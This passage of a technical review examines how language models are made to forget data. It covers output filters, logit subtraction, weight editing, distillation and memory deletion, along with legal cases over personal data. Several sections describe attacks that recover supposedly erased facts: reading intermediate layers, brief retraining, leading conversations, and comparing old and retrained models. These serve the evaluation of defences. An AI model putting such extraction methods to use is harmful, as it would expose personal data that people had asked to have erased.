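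A more direct test compares each method's truth ratios with those of the retain-only model. On the 5 per cent split with Llama 2, the KL divergence was 0.016 for EASE, 0.050 for ULD and 0.268 for SimNPO. The confidence intervals for EASE and ULD overlap, so the evidence that EASE is closer to the retain-only model than ULD is weak.

The MUSE benchmark requires models to forget whole texts. On its news articles, researchers measure how much text a model copies word for word and how well it answers questions about the articles it should forget and those it should keep.

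| Model | Copied text | Forgotten knowledge | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 57.9 | 64.4 | 55.5 |
| Retain-only | 20.2 | 31.7 | 56.0 |
| EASE, tuned for this test | 13.1 | 32.3 | 49.9 |
| EASE, shared settings | 22.7 | 40.7 | 52.0 |
| NPO | 29.1 | 32.9 | 46.5 |
| SimNPO | 46.1 | 60.4 | 50.1 |

The tuned version copied less text than the retain-only model, and the version that kept the β values from the other tests copied slightly more. So the strength of the subtraction matters a good deal, and developers without a retain-only model would have little to guide them in setting it. EASE also failed a test of whether an outsider can tell forgotten articles from unseen ones. It scored 31, where the ideal is 0, though NPO did far worse with 109.

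When Cong and colleagues picked retained examples at random instead of by similarity, the overlap between replies and reference answers on TOFU's retain set fell from 79 to 4 out of 100. The main results come from single training runs. EASE needs an estimated 1.56 times the computation of a single model.

### When the user supplies related facts

Cong and colleagues also tried to recover forgotten answers from the models through a short conversation. The user gives two true facts about a forgotten author, the assistant thanks the user, and the user asks a different question about the same author. These are the overlaps between the models' responses and the true answers to 40 questions.

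| Model | Overlap after the exchange |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.529 |
| Retain-only | 0.429 |
| SimNPO | 0.544 |
| ULD | 0.267 |
| NPO | 0.266 |
| EASE | 0.251 |

They conclude that the conversation fully undid SimNPO while logit subtraction held up, and that changing the weights with gradients is more brittle. But NPO also changes the weights with gradients, and it held up as well as ULD. In the same team's test with mixed questions about two authors, SimNPO had made the model forget almost nothing, so the conversation may have had little to undo.

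The two supplied facts help any model guess, as the retain-only model's score of 0.429 shows. EASE scored much lower, so it suppressed answers that a model without the data would have given. This is useful for secrecy, but it is also the excessive suppression that the team warns about in Proposition 1. The test didn't include DPO with a refusal.

Cong and colleagues attribute the resistance to the software subtracting the helper's logits however the prompt is worded. The subtraction still works only if the helper recognises the fact in its new wording. In one of their examples, a question describes the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa by genre, father's occupation and language. NPO and SimNPO gave her full name. ULD gave "Hsiao Yu-Hsuan", evidently because its helper had failed to suppress the surname. EASE gave someone else's name, "Anita Rao", with full confidence, as a retain-only model would.

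### Banned tokens and rejected drafts

Software can also ban a token by setting its logit to minus infinity. This requires access to the logits, or a setting in the provider's interface that adjusts the scores of chosen tokens. The ban applies in every context, so a model that can't write "Kuwait" also can't discuss the invasion of 1990. Ren and colleagues describe a narrower version that looks up the forgotten text during generation and blocks only tokens that match it in meaning, which again requires a stored copy of the text.

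A filter can instead wait for a finished draft. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* describes a method for copyrighted text, CP-k, that compares the deployed model with a "safe" model that lacks the text. The software accepts a draft y only if

log[p(y) / p_safe(y)] ≤ k

Suppose k is 3 and the deployed model gives the true sentence about Basil a probability of 0.8. If the safe model gives it 0.001, the logarithm of the ratio is 6.7 and the software rejects the draft. If the safe model gives it 0.4, because the surname makes it easy to guess, the logarithm is 0.7 and the draft passes. The filter therefore blocks what the model learned from the forget set, unless the model could have guessed it anyway. But if 91 per cent of drafts fail, the software needs 11 attempts on average to get one that passes.

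GAPVEIL, the paper's own method, uses a model that has gone through unlearning as the reference. It also lowers the probability of tokens from rejected drafts, so a small fixed number of attempts is enough. Another approach, conformal unlearning, has a separate language model judge the drafts.

The simplest filter searches the finished text for words on a forbidden list. It requires only the text and doesn't change the model, the prompt or the logits. It misses paraphrases such as "the Kuwaiti capital" unless someone has added them to the list. Bogen and colleagues add that no filter can control what people do with a reply it lets through, since the same text may be harmless to one reader and useful to another with bad intentions.

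### How this compares with a trained refusal

Whoever runs the software can switch off decoding-time control, including anyone who downloads the weights, so it offers no protection once the weights are published. A trained refusal is still a weak barrier in that case, because removing it takes at least some work.

Shankar and colleagues rank defences by what an attacker can access. They consider suppressing the output enough for copyrighted text when outsiders can only send questions. For memorised personal data, they also want to weaken the model's internal representations, because attackers often know which model they are dealing with and can train on related data.

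The ease of reversing a filter is also an advantage. A developer who blocks the wrong person can correct the mistake within minutes, without having changed the model. Undoing refusal training means going back to an earlier copy of the weights and losing any later training. However, a trained refusal is present in every product that uses the weights, while a filter protects only the products where it is installed.

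Decoding-time controls differ more from one another in precision than they do from refusal training. A good helper can lower the score of one city for one author, while a name filter blocks everything about everyone with that name. These controls can still damage other answers while they run, even though they leave the model's weights unchanged. EASE, for example, lowered the score for retained news. The damage ends when the control is turned off.

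The sensitive data may end up in more places than before. The original model still holds Basil's birthplace, and the helpers in ULD and EASE were trained to learn it too. Someone who steals the deletion helper has a small model that specialises in the facts the company wanted to hide. For MUSE, Cong and colleagues also had an outside language model paraphrase every passage in the forget set, which would be a problem if the passages were medical records. An offset helper is trained to avoid the facts, but comparing its scores before and after training could still show which answers it had learned to push down. Cong and colleagues state that EASE doesn't remove information from the weights, and training a second model on a person's data seems a strange way to comply with their request to erase it.

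### The names ChatGPT would not write

In late 2024, ChatGPT users discovered that a few names would end a chat. 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* reported that typing "David Mayer", "Jonathan Zittrain" or "Jonathan Turley" anywhere in a prompt produced an error message and closed the chat. The same thing happened even when a user asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left.

An Ars Technica report preserved in the AI Incident Database attributed this to a hard-coded filter on the model's output. The blocked names also included Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza. The names caused no trouble in OpenAI's developer interface or testing site, and Willison (2024) found that the block affected only the consumer apps. This is good evidence that the block was separate from the models, which could still give the names to anyone who reached them by another route.

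According to reporting quoted by Mind Matters, OpenAI confirmed that an internal privacy tool had flagged "David Mayer" and said that ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy. OpenAI soon lifted that block, but The Independent found the other names still blocked. OpenAI could reverse one block without retraining anything or affecting the others.

The filter was imprecise. Nobody outside OpenAI knew which David Mayer it was meant for, and the press suggested several, including a dead professor and an heir to the Rothschild family. If a user had pasted in a long legal document that cited Professor Turley even once, the filter would have ended the chat.

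The filter's error message also drew attention to the people on its list. Social media users compiled the names, and journalists then looked for what connected them. Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn't ChatGPT say this dead professor's name* recounts that Hood, an Australian mayor, took legal action after ChatGPT falsely claimed he had been arrested for bribery. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* says a reader noticed the block on Hood's name about a month after he threatened to sue in 2023. Scorza sits on the board of Italy's data protection authority. People can still only guess at the reasons for most of the blocks.

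### Blocking or correcting personal data

In April 2024, the European privacy group noyb filed its first complaint against OpenAI, over a wrong date of birth that ChatGPT gave for a person. OpenAI replied that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. Blocking the person's name stops the wrong date from appearing, but it also blocks every correct statement about them. The model remains as likely as before to produce the wrong date wherever the block doesn't apply.

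The case has moved slowly. According to the log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian authority attempted a settlement in May 2024 and decided in September that the case was not Austria's alone. Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, and it was still pending late that year.

noyb's *Complaint* (2025) for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen in Norway, concerns a much more serious error. Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. All of this was false, but the reply correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. The complaint asks the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model so that it produces accurate results about him. It relies on the GDPR's requirement that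 personal data be accurate, in Article 5(1)(d), and also proposes a fine.

Unlearning is poorly suited to this case because no known document contained the murder story, so there is nothing to put in a forget set. A model retrained without Holmen's real data could still generate a false story about him committing a crime. Shankar and colleagues argue that unlearning is a poor fit for fabrications in general, since no particular training example is responsible for them. A trained refusal would stop the story in ordinary use, but it would not provide the accurate answers sought in the complaint.

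ChatGPT stopped repeating the story before noyb filed the complaint. noyb attributes this to a newer version that searches the web when someone asks about a person. Web search is a form of control through the prompt, because the search results become part of the model's input. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that Holmen and noyb still worry that the false information remains inside the model. But the model may have generated the story while answering, and it is unclear what it would mean for such a story to remain inside it. The more practical worry is that the model might generate another one when it doesn't search the web.

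The Norwegian regulator had handed the lead to Ireland by June 2025. Jansen and Meyerdierks, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), confirmed in October 2026 that the Irish commission was handling the complaint, and noyb's case page still listed it as pending about 20 months after filing. Outside Europe, four Canadian privacy regulators have found that OpenAI broke federal and provincial law in developing and deploying ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Canadian regulators find ChatGPT privacy rules broken from the start* (2026). Their investigation also covered accuracy.

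### Whether weights contain personal data

A company might satisfy an erasure request by blocking outputs if the model's weights don't legally contain personal data. Otherwise, the law can apply to the weights themselves. In a July 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that language models store no personal data and that people's rights apply to the inputs and outputs of the systems that use these models.

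The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, declined to go that far. Its Opinion 28/2024, from December 2024, states that models trained on personal data can't always be considered anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract the personal data from it, or obtain them through queries, using any means reasonably likely to be used. Regulators have to judge this model by model. A refusal or a filter could help prevent people from obtaining the data through queries, but it would do little to prevent extraction if outsiders can get the weights. In that case, the experiments with relearning and rounding would be relevant evidence.

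Courts have faced a similar question in copyright cases, about whether a model's weights contain copies of its training data, and have reached different results. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled for the German music rights society GEMA against OpenAI, finding that song lyrics memorised in a model's weights were copies. A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled in Getty Images' case against Stability AI that an image generator's weights were not an "infringing copy", because the model didn't store the photographs. Both were first-instance decisions, made under different laws and on different evidence. The Munich court had evidence that simple prompts made the model reproduce the lyrics almost word for word.

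Neither ruling settles what Article 17 requires for a person's data. Bogen and colleagues argue that deleting an entire model at one person's request would be an extreme reading of the article, since thousands of other people's data also shaped the weights. They also note that a request to delete training data may have nothing to do with what the model outputs. A company could therefore block a person's name in every output without doing what that person asked.

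## Changing the stored fact or never storing it

A company that has to remove data from a model's weights can try to change what the model has stored or train a model that never stored it. Changing a trained model is much cheaper, but researchers who attack the changed model usually recover much of the information.

### Editing one association

Knowledge editing changes a single fact without general retraining. Of two well-known methods, ROME rewrites feed-forward weights in one layer and MEMIT does so in several. Researchers find suitable layers by copying internal states from one run of the model to another, much as Du and colleagues did to locate facts.

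In matrix form, the feed-forward output introduced earlier, M = Σᵢ mᵢ · vᵢ, becomes M = V·m, where V has the value vectors as its columns and m is the list of activations. Suppose that reading Basil's name produces the activations m*. The editing software first searches for an output t that would make the model answer "Muscat" instead of "Kuwait City". It then changes the matrix so that m* produces t:

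V_new = V + (t − V·m*) · m*ᵀ / (m*·m*)

ROME's own formula also accounts for which other activation patterns are common. In this simplified version, any other pattern m receives a share (m*·m)/(m*·m*) of the change. If another author's name produces a pattern with a share of 0.3, that author's birthplace may shift too. If a reworded question about Basil produces one with a share of only 0.7, the edit may be too weak to hide the city.

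Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, tested how well such edits hide a fact. They deleted one fact at a time from GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights. The basic edit made the model answer "dummy", which worked better than "I don't know". They counted an attack as successful if it produced at most 20 candidate answers that included the true one, because someone can try 20 passwords, or harass a person at 20 possible email addresses.

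Two of the attacks read the model's intermediate layers with the logit lens, which computes logits from a layer's residual stream as if it were the final layer's. One collects the most likely tokens at several layers, and the other collects tokens whose probability rises or falls sharply between neighbouring layers. A third attack samples replies to reworded questions and doesn't need access to the weights. The table shows success rates after ROME edits to 587 facts that GPT-J had known.

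| Aim of the edit | Likeliest tokens | Sharpest changes | Reworded questions | Accuracy lost on neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "dummy" | 36.8% | 37.7% | 29.0% | 3.8 points |
| Make the true answer unlikely | 22.2% | 25.4% | 22.8% | 8.7 points |
| Give a false answer | 99.2% | 99.8% | 20.1% | 9.6 points |
| Flatten the probabilities at several layers | 1.7% | 2.4% | 27.9% | 6.3 points |
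| Make the true answer unlikely in many wordings | 56.4% | 60.7% | 29.3% | 6.2 points |

The "dummy" edit worked almost perfectly on the original question, but an attacker could still find more than a third of the answers. Even with only one candidate answer, one attack succeeded 18 per cent of the time. With MEMIT on a second dataset, the rate reached 89 per cent. Teaching the model a false answer left the true one visible in the intermediate layers almost every time.

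Flattening the probabilities inside the network stopped both attacks on the intermediate layers but did nothing against reworded questions. Adding rewordings to the edit helped only if the attacker used exactly the same ones. Patil and colleagues reduced the leaks with more aggressive edits, but accuracy on neighbouring facts then fell by 27.8 points.

Some of these successes may be guesses. All the answers were single tokens, and 20 candidates will often include the right country or language even if the model never learned the fact. The experiment had no retain-only model to measure how often this happens. But guessing can't easily explain the differences between rows, since every row used the same facts and number of candidates.

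### Scrambling activations

RMU doesn't try to find one association. It picks a layer and trains the model so that text from the forget set produces meaningless activations there:

L_RMU = average of ‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α · average of ‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

Here h is the residual stream after the chosen layer, h₀ is the same quantity in a frozen copy of the original model, and u is a random direction that is fixed during training. c sets the target size of the scrambled activations, and α sets how strongly training preserves the activations on other text. When a question mentions Basil, the layers above receive a vector unrelated to him.

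RMU's loss doesn't specify what the model should say about a forgotten subject, so the model often writes gibberish when asked about one. Training can also lower the loss by scrambling the activations, without changing the weights that hold the fact. This fits the earlier results, in which a probe found little after RMU but retraining on other facts brought most of the answers back.

### Flattening the choice between answers

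Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, propose a method called DF-MCQ that trains the model to have no preference among possible answers. A language model writes 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions about the person to be forgotten. The training then minimises

L = KL(P(choice | question) ‖ uniform distribution)

Suppose the model gives Kuwait City 80 per cent and each of the four other choices 5 per cent. The loss is then about 0.83, and it reaches zero when every choice has 20 per cent. A second term keeps the model's preferences unchanged on questions about other people. The developer doesn't need to know the correct answer, which is useful when that answer is private.

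The researchers tested this on real but mostly obscure people from Wikipedia, such as the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach. Afterwards, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92.7 per cent of open questions about them and Qwen2.5-7B refused 88.2 per cent, although the training questions contained no refusals. When asked about Wattenbach's position in Berlin, the model replied that it couldn't find any information on a person of that name. One would hope for this reply from a chatbot that already admits ignorance about people it doesn't recognise. However, Sun and colleagues checked the model's replies during training and adjusted the learning rate until it refused, so the refusals weren't entirely spontaneous.

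On multiple-choice questions with five options, Llama's accuracy fell from 74.3 to 18.9 per cent, just below the 20 per cent expected from guessing. This is weaker evidence that the fact is gone than it looks, because the training directly flattens the probabilities of the answer letters. A model could learn to ignore the options whenever Wattenbach's name appears and still store his birthplace.

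Yes-or-no questions are a more independent test. When forced to answer, the model said "yes" to 77.6 per cent of true statements and to between 58 and 75 per cent of false ones, depending on the source of the false answers. It still leaned slightly toward the truth, but there were only 23 true statements, and the model could have guessed some nationalities from people's names. The training also lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about related subjects from 76.7 to 63.2 per cent. Sun and colleagues did not retrain the model to see whether the facts would return.

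### Erasing and refusing as separate goals

Two 2026 methods treat erasing a fact and refusing to state it as separate goals. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, a different team from the one that studied toxicity, use a quantity called free energy to separate forgotten questions from the rest:

E = −log Σᵥ exp(zᵥ)

The sum runs over the logits of all tokens. For the logits 5, 2 and 1 in the first example about Basil, E is about −5.07. A low value is meant to indicate a confident answer. Training raises E on the forget set and keeps it low on the retain set. When the model is in use, software calculates E for each reply and substitutes a prepared refusal if E is too high.

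Free energy is an imperfect measure of knowledge because it can change when the output probabilities don't. For example, subtracting 5 from every logit raises E from −5.07 to −0.07, but softmax still gives "Kuwait" a probability of 93.6 per cent. The energy term could therefore reach its target without making the answer less likely. The experiments suggest that the method did more than shift the logits, since it also did best on a combined measure of erasure. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B when the task was to forget 20 TOFU authors. Higher scores are better.

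| Method | Erasure | Retained knowledge | Quality of replies to forgotten questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.07 | 7.46 | 6.14 |
| DPO | 6.12 | 6.83 | 7.28 |
| NPO | 6.63 | 6.61 | 1.01 |
| RMU | 6.95 | 6.71 | 0.26 |
| *Distinguishable Deletion* | 9.55 | 7.43 | 8.68 |

DPO, presumably using the usual "I don't know" replies, produced much better answers than NPO or RMU but erased less. Its erasure score in Qwen2.5-3B was only 2.66. So a model can learn to decline politely well before the measured traces of the answer disappear. The new method's score for reply quality partly reflects refusals that the researchers wrote.

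Yang and colleagues also tested controls that do not change the weights. With a plain instruction, the model recognised 72 per cent of forgotten questions before an attack and 49 per cent under a jailbreak. With the prompt-based method ICUL, the rate fell from 78 to 31 per cent. Two filters still recognised about 95 per cent under attack. Refusal without erasure was therefore fragile when it depended on the model following instructions, but fairly robust when separate software made the decision. The refusal step in *Distinguishable Deletion* is also separate software, so anyone who runs the weights can leave it out.

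*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* instead trains both forgetting and refusal into the weights of models that handle images and text. One part of the loss applies NPO only to the words that contain the secret, such as the name in "The person's name is Jasper Norwood." Another part teaches refusal using a frozen copy of the model, which is told that the information is unavailable. The model writes a reply and learns from the copy's predictions for each token. The training blocks the secret words from these predictions, because the copy might otherwise complete a name that the model has begun to write. A third part of the loss protects other knowledge.

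The researchers removed these parts one at a time from the training of Qwen3-VL-8B. They then asked four-option questions and didn't allow the model to refuse, so guessing would get 25 per cent right.

| Training | Forced-choice accuracy on forgotten facts | Refusal quality, out of 5 | Accuracy on retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parts | 15.8% | 4.42 | 62.3% |
| No suppression of the secret words | 50.0% | 4.10 | 49.2% |
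| No refusal training | 58.3% | 1.09 | 60.2% |
| No protection of other knowledge | 8.3% | 5.00 | 2.2% |

With refusal training alone (second row), the model declined well in ordinary conversation, yet half of its forced choices were correct, compared with 61.7 per cent on the ordinary multiple-choice test before unlearning. Surprisingly, suppressing the secret words without refusal training (third row) left even more correct answers. The two parts evidently work together, which doesn't fit the paper's account that one part removes the knowledge and the other only shapes the reply.

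With all parts in place, accuracy fell below the guessing level. The true answer was spread fairly evenly over the model's second, third and fourth choices, and an attacker who picked among those at random would be right only 28 per cent of the time. On a separate test set, ordinary multiple-choice accuracy was still 40 per cent, down from 60.8. The attacks in the study changed only the prompt, so they don't show whether retraining would restore the facts.

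### Removing a programming skill

Proud and Fram, whose geography experiment showed that models can recognise answers they refuse to give, also tried to make Qwen3-8B forget how to program in Perl. This skill is easy to measure because software can run the programs and test whether they work. They wanted to keep the model's ability to program in two other languages, Python and Bash, and set limits on how much of that ability an edit could destroy.

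With RMU applied to all 36 layers, the share of test problems the model solved fell slowly from 94 per cent to 45.5 per cent over 367 training steps, then dropped to 11.4 per cent in the next six. These figures come from one run. Another method, RepNoise, which pushes activations toward random noise, caused a sharp drop within a single step in all eight runs, and later versions of those models lost too much of their ability in Bash.

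A developer who wants to stop as soon as the skill is gone has little time to do so. Proud and Fram tried to stop the all-layer version automatically in five runs, but three runs damaged Bash too much before reaching the target for Perl. They then added Bash to the retain set and ran five more, and the same thing happened in all five.

All five runs that edited a single layer reached the target without exceeding the limits on other damage, while versions that edited three or more evenly spaced layers did so in at most two of five runs. The target only required the model to lose a little over half of its success rate, so a model that began at 94 per cent could meet it while still solving about 41 per cent. An attack then restored at least half of the lost performance in all five single-layer models by training them on eight examples. Eight programs are far too few to teach a language from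 scratch, so most of the skill must have survived the edit.

Isolated facts were somewhat easier to remove cleanly than Perl. For a set of invented facts about film directors, every choice of layers produced at least two clean results in five runs.

### Looking for the right part to delete

Broad edits damage neighbouring skills, so it would help to find the exact weights or features behind a fact and change only those. Proud and Fram tested four ways of doing this, and none clearly beat editing without locating the fact first.

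The first method divides a network's weights into components that developers could delete separately. In a tiny model with 67 million weights, it failed even on the 34 facts used to fit it. Weak deletions left the facts intact, and stronger ones damaged neighbouring facts or the model's handling of ordinary text. A related method found components linked to film directors in Qwen3-1.7B. Deleting them lowered accuracy from 90 per cent to between 66 and 70 per cent before it began to damage other film facts. Untargeted RMU, an unlearning method, lowered accuracy by about 70 points, but its side effects at that strength had not been checked.

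The third method, PISCES, edits features associated with a concept. After it removed facts about Harry Potter and Ireland from Gemma-2-2B, the facts were harder to recover than from a comparable RMU model. But in several models, facts were just as hard to recover when PISCES edited randomly chosen features, so the difficulty may come from the kind of edit rather than from finding the right features.

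In the last experiment, the researchers reset the embeddings of 140 tokens that stood for particular people, places or things, and recall of the related facts fell to 6 per cent. Copying in the corresponding embeddings from a similar model brought recall back to between 77 and 82 per cent. The copied embeddings carried facts themselves, since they also raised recall from 3 to 60 per cent in a model that had never learned these facts. The approach is also impractical for most chatbots because it needs a separate token for each subject, and only one of 307 names checked in Qwen3 had its own token.

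These experiments used small public models and a limited set of attacks, but they still give reason for caution about maps of where a model stores a fact. Knowing the location doesn't guarantee that anyone can delete the fact.

### Leaving the data out

A developer can avoid the problem by removing the information from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biology that could help someone build a weapon, then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens. A simple program selected documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which were about 8 per cent of the total. In one version, a small classifier then checked these documents and put the harmless ones back. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train the model.

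The filtered models did badly on questions about the removed subject but no worse than unfiltered models on unrelated ones. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, whereas earlier defences, applied after training, usually failed within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text rapidly undid one of the defences tested for comparison but had no effect on the filtered models.

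O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false documents about the subject, hoping that the false claims would make the true facts harder to learn. This brought no clear benefit and often raised the models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the false text taught the models enough about biology to exploit clues in the questions. For example, always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the original version of their main test.

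A filtered model can still use a fact supplied in its prompt. In tests, filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer. A chatbot trained without Basil's biography could find it through a web search and repeat it. Another defence, circuit breaking, scrambles activations much as RMU does. It reduced this problem, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and a supplied passage.

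Filtering also has to happen before training, but most people ask for deletion afterwards. Each request would then require another full training run, unless the company handles many requests together. A blocklist works for a subject with its own vocabulary, but a filter that searches for Basil's name would miss a document that calls him only "the florist's son".

### Suppressing knowledge during training

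Glarou and Jaggi tested in *DETER* (November 2026) whether a model could be made harder to teach a subject than one trained with the data on that subject filtered out. They removed the most medical fifth of a large collection of web text and trained models on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed and counted how many tokens it needed before it could predict such papers as accurately as a model trained on the unfiltered collection.

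These results are for models with about one billion weights. The last two columns show how much less probability each model assigned to correct answers than the unfiltered model did.

| Method | PubMed tokens needed | Added loss, biology | Added loss, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million | 0.44 | 1.27 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million | 1.01 | 3.04 |
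| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.13 | 4.69 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | 0.59 | 4.09 |

Suppression required 20 times as much retraining to recover the knowledge as filtering alone did, and it hardly harmed general text prediction. The advantage was smaller in smaller models, about threefold in one with 113 million weights. The RMU model started out worst at medicine but caught up almost as quickly as the filtered one, so a low score before an attack doesn't reliably predict the score afterwards.

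The 2.09 million tokens are only about 0.01 per cent of the text used to train the model. The filtered model's figure of 0.10 million does not contradict the resistance to 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two studies measured different things. Predicting medical papers depends partly on style and vocabulary, which a model can pick up quickly, while *Deep Ignorance* tested answers to specialised questions. Glarou and Jaggi found that suppressed models stayed behind filtered ones on medical questions even after they had caught up with the unfiltered model on PubMed text.

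Neither number is much evidence about private facts. Anyone can buy a medical textbook and retrain a model on it, but no amount of training on text about other authors would teach a model Basil's random birth date. An attacker who already had a document containing the date wouldn't need the model. Leaving personal data out of training may therefore protect it better than these experiments on whole subjects suggest.

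### Copying a suppressed model into a fresh one

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a model that behaves exactly like a retain-only model has not necessarily lost the data. (This is not the team behind the first toxicity study.) They trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a retain-only model on the English text alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its next-token probabilities closely matched those of the retain-only model in both languages.

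Judged by its outputs, this unlearning was nearly perfect. But when the researchers then trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one relearned it much faster than the other learned it. The same happened with multiplication and division in a model meant to keep only addition and subtraction. A company that checks only whether a model's outputs match those of a retain-only model could therefore approve a model that still holds the data. The result also weakens the case for refusal targets, since even training on the ideal replies left the knowledge in the weights.

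The researchers also used distillation, training a model with random starting weights to imitate the retain-only model's outputs. This model, by contrast, relearned Korean about as slowly as the retain-only model itself. Distillation also worked when the imitated model was imperfect. Lee and colleagues applied Gradient Difference, RMU or a method that flattens the output probabilities, then distilled each unlearned model into a fresh one. The new models resisted relearning much better than the models they imitated, and some came close to a model trained on filtered data.

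Distilling into random weights costs about as much as training a new model. A cheaper version, UNDO, starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

θ_start = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · noise

The copy keeps all its old weights when α is 0 and none of them when α and β are both 1. Distillation then repairs the damage. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data, whereas filtering requires judging every document. These results come from small models and from broad abilities such as a language, although the method also improved resistance on a test of hazardous knowledge.

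None of the teachers had been trained to refuse with DPO. A teacher trained that way could pose a particular risk, because a student copies its teacher's probabilities for all possible tokens. If the teacher outputs "I don't know" but still gives "Kuwait" a probability of 84 per cent after the words "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in", any distillation text with those words would pass the fact on to the student. The student has little chance to learn the fact if the text never mentions Basil.

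### Keeping knowledge in removable parts

Developers can also let the model learn the sensitive data but force it into a part of the network that they can delete after training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested this with biology articles from Wikipedia. It set aside one of the 32 attention heads in a layer and 64 of the layer's 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology. One technique, gradient routing, steers most of what the model learns from biology text into the chosen parts. The separation is incomplete because biology text can still change some of the weights that remain after the deletion.

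Gradient routing and a related technique balanced removing biology knowledge against keeping other knowledge about as well as a weak data filter did, but they needed more computation. Their advantage over filtering is that one training run produces two models, with and without the removable part, so a company could offer the full version to trusted users.

*Memorization Sinks* (2025) applies the idea to text that a model memorises word for word. It analyses a simplified network in which a memorised sequence updates only one set of weights and all other examples update only the rest. Deleting that set removes the direct record of the sequence, because the sequence never directly changed the other weights. Real networks are harder to divide this cleanly, because text about one subject also contains grammar and facts that the model needs elsewhere.

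*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to move hazardous knowledge into a separate part of the model after the original training. It uses a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks, called experts. Hazardous text updates only a set of target experts, while ordinary text updates only the original ones, with the router's scores for the target experts set to minus infinity. The paper argues that the hazardous knowledge in the original experts is then no longer reinforced and decays. This claim most needs testing, because nothing in the training directly pushes those experts to lose a fact they already hold.

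All these methods require developers to know in advance which data someone might want to remove. That is realistic for hazardous biology, but it isn't realistic to give a model a separate removable part for every person in a web-scale dataset.

### When the old model is still available

Even retraining a model without a person's data can expose that data if outsiders can still use the earlier model. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes an attack that compares the two models' logits. Text that became less likely after retraining points to the deleted data.

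Suppose the old model has only partly memorised what Basil's father did for a living. It gives "teacher" a probability of 40 per cent, "florist" 30 and "doctor" 30. The retrained model gives them 56, 2 and 42 per cent. Neither model ranks the right answer, "florist", first, but the old model gives it 15 times the probability that the new one does, while the other two answers have become more likely. Anyone who compares the two models can see that "florist" was the deleted fact, and that somebody asked for its deletion.

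The attack uses the old model to guide the retrained one as it generates text, and filters out unsuitable tokens. In some cases, this doubled the success rate of data extraction. It worked on TOFU and on a simulated set of medical diagnoses. The leak comes from comparing the two models, so the retrained model on its own reveals no more than before. A company that serves its models online can withdraw the old version, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. The comparison would presumably be harder to interpret if the model were retrained for many deletion requests at once.

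### Deleting from a separate memory

Many assistants also store facts outside their weights, in a record of earlier conversations. Deleting such a fact should be much easier because the software can track where each item came from. Ramesh (2026) tested this in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* with Gemma 3, whose weights stayed frozen. The software recorded which stored vectors came from each exchange. When the user asked to forget an exchange, the software excluded its vectors and recalculated how much each remaining vector should count.

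In one conversation, the user first mentioned a mortgage approval of $350,000 and later updated it to $400,000. When told to forget the update, the assistant still answered $400,000. After the update was deleted, it answered $350,000, as did an assistant whose memory the software had rebuilt from the conversation without the update.

Across 96 conversations, the deleted answer appeared in 15 after deletion, in 13 after a rebuild without the record, and in 54 when the assistant had only an instruction to forget. The 13 cases are the baseline, because an assistant can sometimes infer the answer from the rest of the conversation or from general knowledge. The difference between 15 and 13 is too small to show that deletion was worse than rebuilding, but the test wasn't designed to show that they were equivalent.

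The deletion left traces. The assistant had processed later parts of the conversation while the deleted exchange was still in memory, so the surviving vectors may reflect it. An attack designed to distinguish edited memories from those that had never held the record succeeded somewhat more often than chance for each of 16 records. In a smaller test, the deletion also made the deleted answer less likely than if it had never been in memory, which could alert an attacker.

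Rebuilding avoids these traces, as long as no later message repeats the deleted fact. It was also faster, since the unmodified model could reread a short conversation without the record in 0.7 seconds, while updating the edited memory took about 25 seconds in Ramesh's implementation. Getting the equivalent of a retain-only model, which requires a training run when the fact is in the weights, therefore takes less than a second when the fact is in a short conversation.
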